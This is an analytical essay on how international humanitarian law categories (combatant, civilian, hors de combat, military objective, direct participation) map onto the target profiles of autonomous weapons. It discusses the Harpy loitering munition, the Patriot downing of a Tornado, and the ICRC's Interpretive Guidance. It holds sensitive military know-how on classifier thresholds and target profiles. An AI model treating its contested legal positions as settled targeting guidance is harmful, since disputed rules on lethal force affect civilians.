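# Combatant Status and Other Disputed Legal Categories as Targets for Autonomous Weapons

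## The legal categories and how weapon software matches targets

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, permits attacks on enemy combatants and military objectives. It forbids attacks on civilians, civilian objects and soldiers who can no longer fight. Lawyers call the duty to tell these apart the principle of distinction. With most weapons, a person applies this principle, such as a rifleman, a pilot or a staff officer working through a list of targets. An autonomous weapon system strikes a target that no person has picked out, so the people who build and launch it must translate the legal distinction in advance into something a sensor can measure.

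Matching a warship to a legal category is fairly easy, but doing the same for a man carrying a rifle at the edge of a village is much harder, and only partly for technical reasons. Whether the law protects him from attack may depend on what he is doing, why he is doing it and which state's interpretation of the law is used.

### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, offers a widely shared definition of autonomous weapons. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after a person activates them. Sensors register heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon compares these readings with a stored pattern,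 called a target profile, and strikes if they match. A profile might combine the infrared signature of one type of armoured vehicle with the speed and direction at which it usually travels. Because the profile describes a type of object rather than a particular one, the person who activates the weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when or where.

The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition, and so do Human Rights Watch and many scholars. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and complain that it is too broad for most purposes. It covers weapons that an operator can override. It does not require artificial intelligence either, so landmines qualify, as do missile-interception systems and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the emissions of enemy radars. Governments have sometimes preferred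 a stricter test. British doctrine in 2017 kept the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the same document declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect a political motive, and the Ministry of Defence has since softened the wording. (Negotiators in Geneva agreed on a definition of their own in 2026, close to the American one but for lethal systems only.)

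The broad definition is the useful one for the problem of distinction, because it captures what a mine and an AI-guided drone have in common. The drone is far more sophisticated, but both weapons use a pattern of sensor readings in place of a person's judgment about the target.

Guided missiles and decision-support systems fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person decides what to strike. If an operator sees a tank on a screen, marks it, and fires a missile that locks on and follows it, the missile steers itself, but the operator chose the target. If software searches hours of drone footage and puts the tank at the top of a ranked list from which an officer orders a strike, the software is a decision-support system, because it only recommends targets and people apply the force. A munition is autonomous if someone releases it to circle over an area and it dives on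 the first thing that matches its profile for a tank. The munition and the ranking software may well run the same program, but a person looks at the ranking software's result before the strike. This distinction leaves open how much that look is worth when the list is long and time is short.

### The categories in Additional Protocol I

Most of the legal definitions come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, which are chiefly wars between states. The ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* gives the official text. The basic rule, in Article 48, is that each side must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian property from military objectives throughout the conflict, and may direct its operations only against military objectives.

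Article 43 defines combatants as the members of a party's armed forces, except for medical personnel and chaplains. "Armed forces" includes every organised group under a command responsible to that party. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who belongs neither to this category nor to a few related ones, such as inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Because civilians are defined by exclusion, anyone writing a target profile has no list of features that civilians share.

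Under Article 51(3), civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define direct participation. The ICRC has published criteria, but some states reject parts of them.

Soldiers can gain protection from attack. Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. A person is hors de combat if the enemy holds him in its power, if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or if wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left him unable to defend himself. In each case he must also refrain from any hostile act and not try to escape. The article protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat.

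Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank will nearly always pass, but a hotel may pass while troops are sleeping in it and fail after they leave.

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) of the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

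By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol. Several major military powers had not, including the United States, Iran and Pakistan, which signed it in December 1977, and Israel, India and Turkey, which never signed. The ICRC considers much of its content binding on them anyway, because it counts the rule of distinction, the loss of protection through direct participation in hostilities and the protection of people hors de combat as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt is less clearly customary. The ICRC attributes it to the protocol, and describes the general duty as assessing whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack". A designer working for a state outside the protocol may therefore have to look elsewhere for a default answer in unclear cases.

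The categories change again in non-international armed conflicts, such as civil wars, where the enemy is not a state. The ICRC's *Civilian person*, an entry in its online casebook, defines civilians in these conflicts as everyone who belongs to neither state armed forces nor an organised armed group. Whether someone is a civilian can therefore depend on what counts as belonging to a group that has no uniform and publishes no list of members.

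### Status and conduct

An enemy soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the armed forces, even while he is cooking or asleep, unless he is hors de combat. A civilian becomes a lawful target only by taking a direct part in hostilities, and only while doing so. According to the ICRC's casebook, a court may also punish a captured civilian merely for having fought, but not a captured soldier, because he had a right to fight.

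Combatant status is often visible, and the law encourages this. Article 44(3) obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly during the engagement and while deploying beforehand in view of the enemy. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a Texas National Security Review article that defends autonomous weapons against their critics, argues that when both sides wear distinctive dress and use recognisable equipment, distinction is mostly a matter of object recognition, and that machines can already tell whether clothing matches an enemy uniform. This seems right, but medics, chaplains and the wounded wear the uniform too, so a match shows that someone belongs to the armed forces but not whether the law protects them from attack.

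Conduct, by contrast, has to be interpreted. The same article concedes that acting as a lookout, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to a combat unit and laying a roadside bomb can all amount to direct participation, and that all are hard to detect. It proposes treating everyone without a uniform as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence to the contrary, such as the person pointing a weapon at friendly troops. Under that rule, object recognition becomes useful again.

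A weapon built on that principle would probably strike few people who had kept out of the fighting. It would also not attack the lookout or the man on the phone, both of whom may be lawful targets. A commander might accept that limit. But the weapon can handle the category because its designers have excluded a large part of it, and an army fighting insurgents may well want to include that part.

### From a camera image to a match

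Simple weapons use fixed rules to match targets to a profile. A mine's fuse responds to a certain weight, and an anti-radiation missile responds to certain radio signals. More recent weapons can use a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort inputs into categories. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, outline the common training method, supervised learning. People collect many inputs, such as photographs, and label each with the category they think it belongs to. Engineers set some of the photographs aside, adjust the program on the rest until its outputs reproduce the labels, and then test it on the ones they set aside. Colijn and Podar stress that none of this works unless someone has first sorted potential targets into categories.

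A drone's camera might record a frame showing a man in a lane, wearing ordinary clothes and holding something long. The computer stores the frame as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The program reduces the grid to features, which are measurable properties that help to separate one category from another, such as the outline of a body, a thin straight object near the hands, the angle of that object, and the pattern of the clothing. (In modern neural networks, the training process determines which features count, and engineers often cannot say exactly what they are.) The classifier uses the features to compute a score for the category "armed person", say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weapon treats a person as a target if the score is above a decision threshold, which someone has set beforehand. The man would match the target profile at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.90.

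A lawyer would want to know whether the same man belongs to the enemy's forces or, if he is a civilian, whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities at that moment. She would also want to know whether he is wounded or trying to surrender. The score measures only how closely the frame resembles frames that people labelled "armed". The rifle is a proxy feature, something measurable that stands in for a legal fact a camera cannot record.

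The label "armed" replaced the legal category long before the flight, when somebody chose the labels. A person sorting photographs can usually see whether a picture shows a rifle, but she cannot see membership or purpose, so she could only label what was visible.

A classifier of this sort can match someone who does not belong in the category (a false positive) or fail to match someone who does (a false negative). Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. If the scores were reliable probabilities, the best threshold would follow from the weight given to each error. If F is the harm of striking a civilian and M is the harm of missing a fighter, then striking a person who is a fighter with probability p has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and holding fire has an expected harm of pM. Striking is therefore the lesser harm only when p is greater than F/(F + M).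 If striking a civilian is considered nineteen times as bad as missing a fighter, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Additional Protocol I does not specify a ratio. Its presumption of civilian status suggests that F should be much larger than M, but someone still has to choose the number that goes into the code, and that choice is a legal and moral one.

When fighters are rare, a larger share of a classifier's matches are wrong. If 1,000 men pass under the camera and 20 of them are fighters, a classifier that correctly matches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly matches 2 per cent of everyone else will pick out 18 fighters and about 20 civilians. More than half of its matches are wrong, although both error rates seem low.

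Ordinary accuracy tests also cannot reveal one kind of mistake. Engineers record an error when the classifier's output disagrees with the label, so the test can catch the mistake if the output is "armed" for a man holding a broom. But if he is holding a rifle to guard his livestock, the output "armed" agrees with the label "armed", and he is still a civilian. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* acknowledges that civilians in some civil conflicts need to go armed and carry the same weapons as the fighters. A classifier could label 99 per cent of its test images from such a conflict correctly, and its users would still have little idea how often it would select a lawful target.

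The legal status of a false positive is disputed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* imagines an enemy command centre in a city, full of soldiers but also staffed by five to ten civilians. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would misclassify mops as rifles and telephone receivers as pistols. The article argues that using the drone is lawful and that the attacker must choose it over the bomb. On its account, the commander directs the attack at the command centre, a military objective, and the civilian deaths are incidental harm, as they would be if the bomb were used.

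The ICRC instead treats each instance in which the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, which began when a human activated the system. On that reading, someone has attacked the cleaner, and the user had to make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. The comparison with the bomb is persuasive inside a building that an army could lawfully destroy anyway. It is much less persuasive for a drone that searches a village, where there may be no such building and who is killed depends only on the software's matches.

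### Four sources of difficulty

When an autonomous weapon selects the wrong person, or people disagree about whether it did, the cause may be its sensors, facts about intent or context, the law, or the passage of time. These causes require different remedies.

Sometimes a weapon's sensor data fails to capture a relevant fact that is visible in principle. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements can look alike in sensor data. A person standing nearby would rarely confuse them, and a sharper camera or a longer sequence of frames might let a machine tell them apart too. For this kind of problem, it is reasonable to expect that better optics and image recognition will widen the range of cases in which a weapon can perform reliably.

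Better cameras don't help a weapon identify facts that depend on intent or context. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He is a lawful target during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy, but not if he wants them for personal gain, because he is then not taking a direct part in hostilities. The two thefts could look identical on film. An intercepted call or an informant's report might reveal his purpose, but a profile based on appearance and movement does not include that evidence.

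In other cases the facts are clear but lawyers disagree about the rule, as with the white flag. The ICRC lists Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic among the states that regard it as a sign of surrender. Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States are among those that take it as a wish to negotiate. Annotators in two armies could therefore label the same photograph differently, and each army's classifier could still score perfectly on its own test. Collecting more photographs would not settle the disagreement. A government has to decide which reading it accepts and should say so, because otherwise whoever writes the labelling instructions will decide.

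Finally, a correct classification can become outdated. A soldier becomes hors de combat as soon as a wound leaves him unable to defend himself, and a civilian regains protection when he stops taking part in hostilities. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activating it, so the ICRC expects the user to allow for every relevant change that is reasonably foreseeable throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. Slower changes, such as the new uniforms and altered legal definitions that Colijn and Podar mention, can also make old labels wrong, a problem that engineers call concept drift. Article 57 obliges an attacker to break off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. An operator with a live picture and a way to intervene can do that. Once a munition is out of contact, only its own software can detect the change, and only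 if the change affects something its sensors measure.

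## Radars and vehicles as targets

Most of these difficulties do not arise with an air-defence radar. It belongs to an army, serves a military purpose, and can work only by sending out radio waves, which a receiver can detect from many kilometres away. A weapon that homes in on those waves does not have to interpret anyone's behaviour. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing such a weapon, the Harpy, in the 1980s, and it is still about the best case for letting a machine choose its targets.

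### How the Harpy finds a radar

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target and dives into it. Its manufacturer, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025) and claims more than forty years of field experience with it. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists a range of 200 kilometres, an endurance of nine hours, and Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users. Watts and Bode compiled these details from public sources, including marketing material, and warn that such sources do not show which automated functions armies actually use.

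In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes how the Harpy attacks a radar. Before launch, people define the area to search and compile a library of the radio signatures of known hostile air-defence systems. A signature is the pattern that distinguishes one type of radar from another, such as the frequency and timing of its pulses. The Harpy flies to the area and circles while its receiver scans for transmissions, and its computer compares each one with the library. If one matches, the Harpy dives onto the source without anyone confirming the target. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

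IAI advertises that users can launch the Harpy without knowing where the target is. The crew chooses a type of radar and an area but no particular radar, which makes the weapon autonomous. An anti-radiation missile fired at one radar that an operator has already found uses a similar signal only to improve its aim, which Sari does not count as selecting a target.

A radar's signal is a much better proxy for the radar's legal status than the rifle in the earlier example, which was a poor proxy for membership of an armed force. The legal test is whether an object contributes effectively to military action, and an air-defence radar does so by detecting aircraft, which it cannot do without transmitting. The weapon therefore measures the activity that makes the radar worth attacking. Sari similarly argues that the Harpy confirms its target by the feature that defines the category, so once people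 have settled the category, matching an object to it requires no separate judgment about what the object is.

The signal also remains a reliable indicator over time, because a wrecked radar stops transmitting, whereas a burnt-out tank may still match a camera's profile of a tank. The Harpy will miss a working radar that its crew has switched off. Such a radar usually remains a lawful target, but missing it harms no civilians.

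A signature identifies a type of equipment but does not reveal who is operating it. Two countries at war may own the same model, and so may a neutral neighbour. People label signatures in a library as hostile with a particular enemy in mind, and their judgment holds only for the area and period they considered. An enemy can also transmit false signals, and the ICRC expects the user to understand how a weapon will react to such deception before activating it.

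IAI's other products suggest that the operator's role can depend on the sensor. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a related munition that uses a camera to look for tanks, command posts and supply depots, while a remote operator supervises the mission and can abort it. The Mini Harpy carries both a camera and a sensor that homes in on transmissions. Watts and Bode cite a report that it can attack by itself when it homes in on a transmission, but that a person guides it against anything that does not transmit. That division would be sensible. But IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), a brochure more recent than that report, offers "automatic search and engagement" of targets "of all types", whether or not they emit. "Automatic" may still leave room for a person to approve the strike. If it does not, the Mini Harpy lacks the restriction to transmitting targets that made the original Harpy comparatively easy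 to defend.

### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty to verify targets under Article 57 into four parts, so one can ask which parts a machine performs.

If an army receives a report of a mobile rocket launcher in a wood, its staff first gather information about the object and its surroundings, for instance from aerial photographs and intercepted messages. They then assess the information's reliability by asking whether it is recent, whether a second source supports it, and whether the enemy may have planted it. In the third step, legal characterisation, they apply the definition of a military objective to the facts. This is the only one of the four steps that the treaty states expressly. In the last step, individuation, they confirm that the object about to be struck is the one they assessed. Sari points out that an attacker can know that rocket launchers in general are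 military objectives without knowing whether the object under the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

Armies already divide these tasks among several people, sometimes over several weeks. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, analysts assemble a file on the target, others check the intelligence, and a headquarters formally decides whether the target is lawful. Only the final step, positive identification just before the strike, connects the file to a physical object. With an autonomous weapon, people can complete the earlier steps in advance, but the software has to make the identification, because nobody knows beforehand which object it will find. Sari concludes that verification cannot be complete at activation, while the ICRC requires the user to assess the lawfulness of every possible strike by then.

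Sari compares the Harpy with a second configuration modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets with a camera and trained software. In its standard use, the pilot chooses the type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon. According to Rafael, the user's own rules determine whether the weapon may strike something else if it cannot find that target. The company has mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target only as a possible future addition.

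Sari then imagines a weapon that extends the real one. An army sends it to search an area for two kinds of vehicle, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them are. The right-hand column of the table describes this hypothetical munition.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Hypothetical SPICE-250-type munition |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile the signature library and choose the area. The weapon detects transmissions there. | People build profiles of several vehicle types and choose the area. The weapon searches it with a camera and detects candidates. |
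| Reliability assessment | People set how close a match must be. The weapon tests each transmission against that standard. | People set the required level of certainty. The weapon classifies each vehicle from learned visual features. |
| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch, by deciding that these radars are military objectives. | People complete it before launch for each type of vehicle, unless the software can later alter its own profiles or thresholds. |
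| Individuation | The weapon confirms that this transmitter matches the library and strikes at once. | The weapon ranks the matching vehicles by criteria that people have set, tracks the chosen one and confirms the match before impact. |

People make the basic legal decision in both cases, but the second weapon has much more to get right. It identifies targets by visual features associated with military vehicles in its training images, and the strength of the match depends on how well those features distinguish a self-propelled gun from a tracked excavator. It also has to follow a moving vehicle between detection and impact. If the vehicle passes under trees and a different one comes out, the earlier identification no longer applies. The Harpy has no such interval between identifying its target and committing to the attack, and it can check throughout its dive whether the signal is still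 there.

When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires choosing the one whose destruction is likely to endanger civilians least. A munition that finds three guns and ranks them by military value alone would not apply this rule. Sari thinks the rule may apply to such a weapon, and that nobody can fully comply with it until the weapon has found the possible targets.

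Sari's remaining worry is about software that learns. Rafael's publicity refers to software that learns a target's characteristics before the strike. If all the learning takes place before launch, people can at least test the result. But if the software kept adjusting its target profiles or its required level of certainty in flight, it would be changing the category that people had approved, and it would be hard to argue that they had completed the legal characterisation. Rafael's wording suggests that the learning ends before launch, so the objection applies more to a design someone might build than to the existing weapon.

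### Military by nature, location, purpose or use

Radars, air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns are military objectives by nature, meaning that armies build and use them for war. The ICRC puts tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets, warships and missiles in the same group. Article 52(2) also covers objects that contribute to military action because of their location, current use or intended use. These are ordinarily civilian objects, and they are lawful targets only while those circumstances last.

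One of the ICRC's examples is a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. It may become a military objective by purpose, which means its intended future use. The reason for attacking the bridge lies in the enemy's plans, which do not change how it looks. A target profile for bridges would therefore match every bridge in the area, including those that only farmers use. An officer who has learned of the enemy's plans can aim a guided missile at that bridge, and an autonomous search would add very little.

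The problem with a lorry is usually timing. A civilian lorry that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front is a military objective by use, but only while that use continues. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the states negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva, gives the similar case of a civilian bus that carries troops but has gone back to carrying civilians by the time of the strike. The bus has the same outline whether it is carrying troops or civilians.

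Pickups are difficult to identify as targets even when nothing about them changes, because soldiers and civilians drive the same models at the same time. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A camera could pick out a machine gun bolted to the back but not ammunition under a tarpaulin, which may make the pickup just as lawful a target. An army that attacks only pickups with visible guns will miss many of the vehicles it wants to hit, while one that attacks any pickup on a certain road is relying on an assumption about who uses that road.

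The ICRC contrasts these vehicles with a submarine, which is less likely to be mistaken for a merchant ship because of its sonar signature, shape and movement. It wants autonomous weapons used only against targets whose legal classification is unlikely to change between activation and strike. For objects, this means those that are military by nature. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text contained such a limit, but the draft report of July 2026 does not, and the ICRC has asked governments to restore it.

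Even with that limit, whether a target profile is acceptable depends heavily on what else is in the area. The ICRC would regard activating a weapon against a type of military troop carrier as an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it as well. The carrier is military by nature, but the profile is too broad to exclude the civilian vehicles there. The same profile might be acceptable on a stretch of desert with no civilian traffic.

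### The Patriot and the Tornado

The risk of a loose profile is easier to see when the target category is not in legal doubt. On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which would have been a military objective by any definition.

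According to the board of inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent the object an electronic query and received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon, because people decided to fire, but its software had done the same job as a target profile by classifying the object as a missile.

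According to the board, the Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the electronic query. The programmed criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent towards the airfield. The board concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

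Broad criteria made sense because a battery that fails to recognise an unfamiliar missile may be destroyed by it. But, like a low decision threshold, they reduced the risk of missing a missile and increased the danger to aircraft. People had made that choice long before the Tornado took off, and the battery's crew saw only its result on their screen.

The electronic query was part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station or aircraft sends a signal and friendly equipment replies automatically. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working. But the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft were using in Iraq, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. Ground staff had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found nothing wrong, and there was evidence that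 the navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the crew did not know about, most likely a power supply failure, which the cockpit warning might not have shown. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. The effect of the missing Mode 1 codes is less certain. The board thought their absence had made the accident more likely, but if the whole unit had lost power, the Tornado could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

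The Patriot differed most from the Harpy in treating the absence of a signal as one indication of an enemy, whereas the Harpy attacks when it receives a particular signal. Enemy missiles do not reply to identification queries, but a friendly aircraft also fails to reply if its transmitter is broken or if it is queried in a mode for which the battery has no codes. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy unless the operators know that the equipment at both ends is working, and that night they had no way of knowing.

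In Sari's terms, the legal characterisation was sound, but there were problems in the other three parts. The battery had gathered too little information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters.) The broad criteria and the misleading silence then weakened the assessment of reliability, and the individuation was wrong as a result.

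The crew might have caught the mistake, but their training made that less likely. The Ministry of Defence summary says that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, and had spent less time on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person did approve this attack, but the approval provided little protection because the crew had only a minute to act and no independent information.

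Caplin (2004), a defence minister reporting the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The board criticised the rules of engagement and the planning of air routes as well as the software. The database of AI incidents that holds a copy of The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) also lists another Patriot misclassification, which killed a US Navy pilot. All three people killed in these incidents were combatants on the Patriot's own side, so the law protecting civilians was not directly at issue. But a descending flight path and a silent transmitter do not distinguish a military aircraft from a civilian one.

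### The surroundings of a lawful target

When a weapon's targets are limited to a narrow category of purpose-built military equipment, the people who launch it can make a legal decision in advance and reasonably expect it to remain correct. This advantage explains why armies have mostly limited autonomous weapons to attacking missiles, radars and warships. The weapon must still identify each object correctly, and even then an attack may be unlawful.

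The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sari points out that nobody can judge this without knowing where the actual target is and what surrounds it. Watts and Bode list a radio receiver as the original Harpy's only sensor. It can distinguish one type of radar from another but cannot detect a block of flats beside the radar.

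Sari considers three ways to deal with this problem. The weapon could send its sensor data back to a person, which takes time. Its software could weigh civilian harm against military advantage, though few experts think present systems can do so. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian property nearby, which is technically easier but makes the weapon less useful. A weapon with only a radio receiver cannot do any of these properly, because each requires information about the surroundings.

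Protecting civilians from the Harpy therefore depends mainly on where and when people send it. The ICRC reports that armies use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep them out, and that operators supervise nearly all of these weapons and can intervene. A Harpy sent over open desert may be away from civilians, but IAI sells it as a "fire and forget" weapon, which implies that no operator supervises it after launch.

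## Civilians who take part in fighting and the disputed Red Cross criteria

A Harpy's crew can load a library of enemy radar signatures, but no army has a comparable library for people who fight without uniforms. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they participate directly in hostilities, but Additional Protocol I does not define direct participation, so anyone who writes labelling instructions for a weapon's training images must find a definition elsewhere. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) gives the most widely accepted one, in ten recommendations on who counts as a civilian, which acts amount to direct participation and how long the loss of protection lasts. States and military lawyers dispute several of these recommendations. The disputes concern people whom an army fighting insurgents is likely to meet,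 such as a man who builds bombs in a workshop or a farmer who fights at night.

### Five meetings without a consensus

Nils Melzer, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote the text after five informal meetings in The Hague and Geneva between 2003 and 2008. The ICRC had started the project with the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law. At each meeting, 40 to 50 lawyers from armed forces, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations took part in a personal capacity.

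The organisers wanted a consensus document but did not get one. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, explains why in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. He took part throughout and presented one of the papers on which the discussions centred. Parts of the final draft were so contentious that a significant number of experts, including Schmitt, asked the ICRC to delete their names, because they feared that readers would take a name on the list as support. The ICRC then published the text without naming any participants. In the foreword, its president, Jakob Kellenberger, wrote that the views were the ICRC's alone and could not bind anyone, since only states make international law, through treaties or through practice that they regard as legally required.

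This is a dissenter's account, but Melzer's footnotes largely support it. They record disagreements among the experts over home-made bombs, civilians who volunteer as human shields, and whether soldiers must capture an enemy when they can. They also show that most of the experts supported much of the basic scheme, including some parts that Schmitt later criticized.

### The three criteria

Under the Guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria together.

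An act reaches the threshold of harm if it is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. Military harm need not involve violence. Melzer's examples include clearing the enemy's mines, tapping the phones of its high command, and guarding captured soldiers so that their comrades cannot free them. A sniper who shoots at civilians also reaches the threshold, even if the shooting has no military effect. Someone who puts up a roadblock or cuts off a water supply does not reach it unless this hampers the armed forces. A villager who refuses to tell soldiers where the enemy is does not reach it either. The harm only has to be likely, so planting a bomb that fails to explode still counts.

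Direct causation is the criterion that excludes the most people. Much of the population of a country at war contributes to the war effort, for instance by growing food or repairing roads, and a broad test would make nearly all of them targets. Melzer therefore requires the act to bring about the harm in one causal step. This excludes people who finance a war, recruit for it or make its weapons, because they build up a capacity to do harm that someone else later uses.

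Whether someone takes a direct part in fighting does not depend on whether their contribution was indispensable. An army cannot fight without food, but the people who supply it take no direct part. One of several lookouts at an ambush does, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Distance and delay are not decisive either. A person who sets a timed explosive and leaves causes the harm directly, while a person who brings meals to soldiers under fire does not.

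By itself, the one-step rule would exempt many of the specialists on whom modern attacks depend. Melzer avoids this by including any act that is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated tactical operation. In a drone strike, one person may fly the aircraft while others illuminate the target, control the missiles and relay orders. All of them take a direct part, though few would cause any harm on their own. The experts also discussed a civilian woman who kept looking into a building where troops had taken cover, to show attackers their position. She was a participant because that information was valuable to the attack, though on film she might have looked like a curious neighbour.

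A similar problem arises with a civilian who drives an ammunition lorry. He is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities if he takes shells to a gun position at the front, but he is not if he takes them from a factory to a port for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone. The lorry is a military objective on both journeys, but on the journey to the port an attacker must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when judging proportionality. A camera above the road would record the same lorry and crates each time, so an annotator would need to know where the lorry was going to label the two journeys correctly.

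The third criterion, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to support one side in the conflict by harming another. It excludes ordinary crime, most rioting and self-defence against unlawful violence. Schmitt gives the example of stealing military equipment to sell it, which matches the ICRC's example of the thief at the military base. The nexus depends on the purpose an observer can infer from the act and its setting, not on the participant's private motives. Most of the experts preferred this approach because soldiers do not have to establish whether someone is acting under duress or how old he is. Civilians forced to fight and child soldiers can therefore count as taking a direct part in hostilities.

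Melzer concedes that gangsters and pirates are often hard to classify during armed conflicts. He would ask whether the conduct, in its circumstances, can reasonably be perceived as designed to help one side. Those circumstances may include which group controls a district or what started a feud between two villages. Soldiers who have spent months in the area may know these things, but the images used to train a classifier will not show them.

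### When participation begins and ends

Direct participation includes preparation for a specific hostile act. Melzer gives the example of loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack in the area of hostilities. The loader takes a direct part even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew chooses the target in flight. Moving bombs from a factory to an airfield store for unspecified later use is only indirect participation.

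The journey to an attack counts as participation once the person sets out to carry out the attack. The journey back counts until he has physically separated himself from the operation, for instance by hiding his weapon and returning to other activities. A man who has fired on a patrol and is walking home with his rifle therefore remains a lawful target. Once he has hidden the rifle and gone back to his fields, he is protected again, even if the patrol is still looking for him. In answers to a 2004 questionnaire, a majority of the experts accepted the outward journey as participation and, more hesitantly, the return. Some feared that counting the return would encourage unnecessary killing.

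A civilian who repeatedly takes part in fighting loses protection from attack each time and regains it each time he stops. Lawyers call this the revolving door. Melzer defends it as an intended feature of the law, arguing that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Between his attacks, soldiers may use force against him only under the rules of law enforcement or self-defence.

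Members of organised armed groups do not regain protection from attack between operations, as civilians do under the "revolving door". If they did, government soldiers could be attacked at any time but their opponents could not, and Melzer thinks the disadvantaged army would lose respect for the law. He therefore treats members as the armed forces of a non-state party, whom the enemy may attack at any time.

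Membership, however, requires a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight may have such a function before his first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not have one, and neither do people who only buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons outside specific operations. They remain civilians however long they stay with the group, unless their role also includes fighting.

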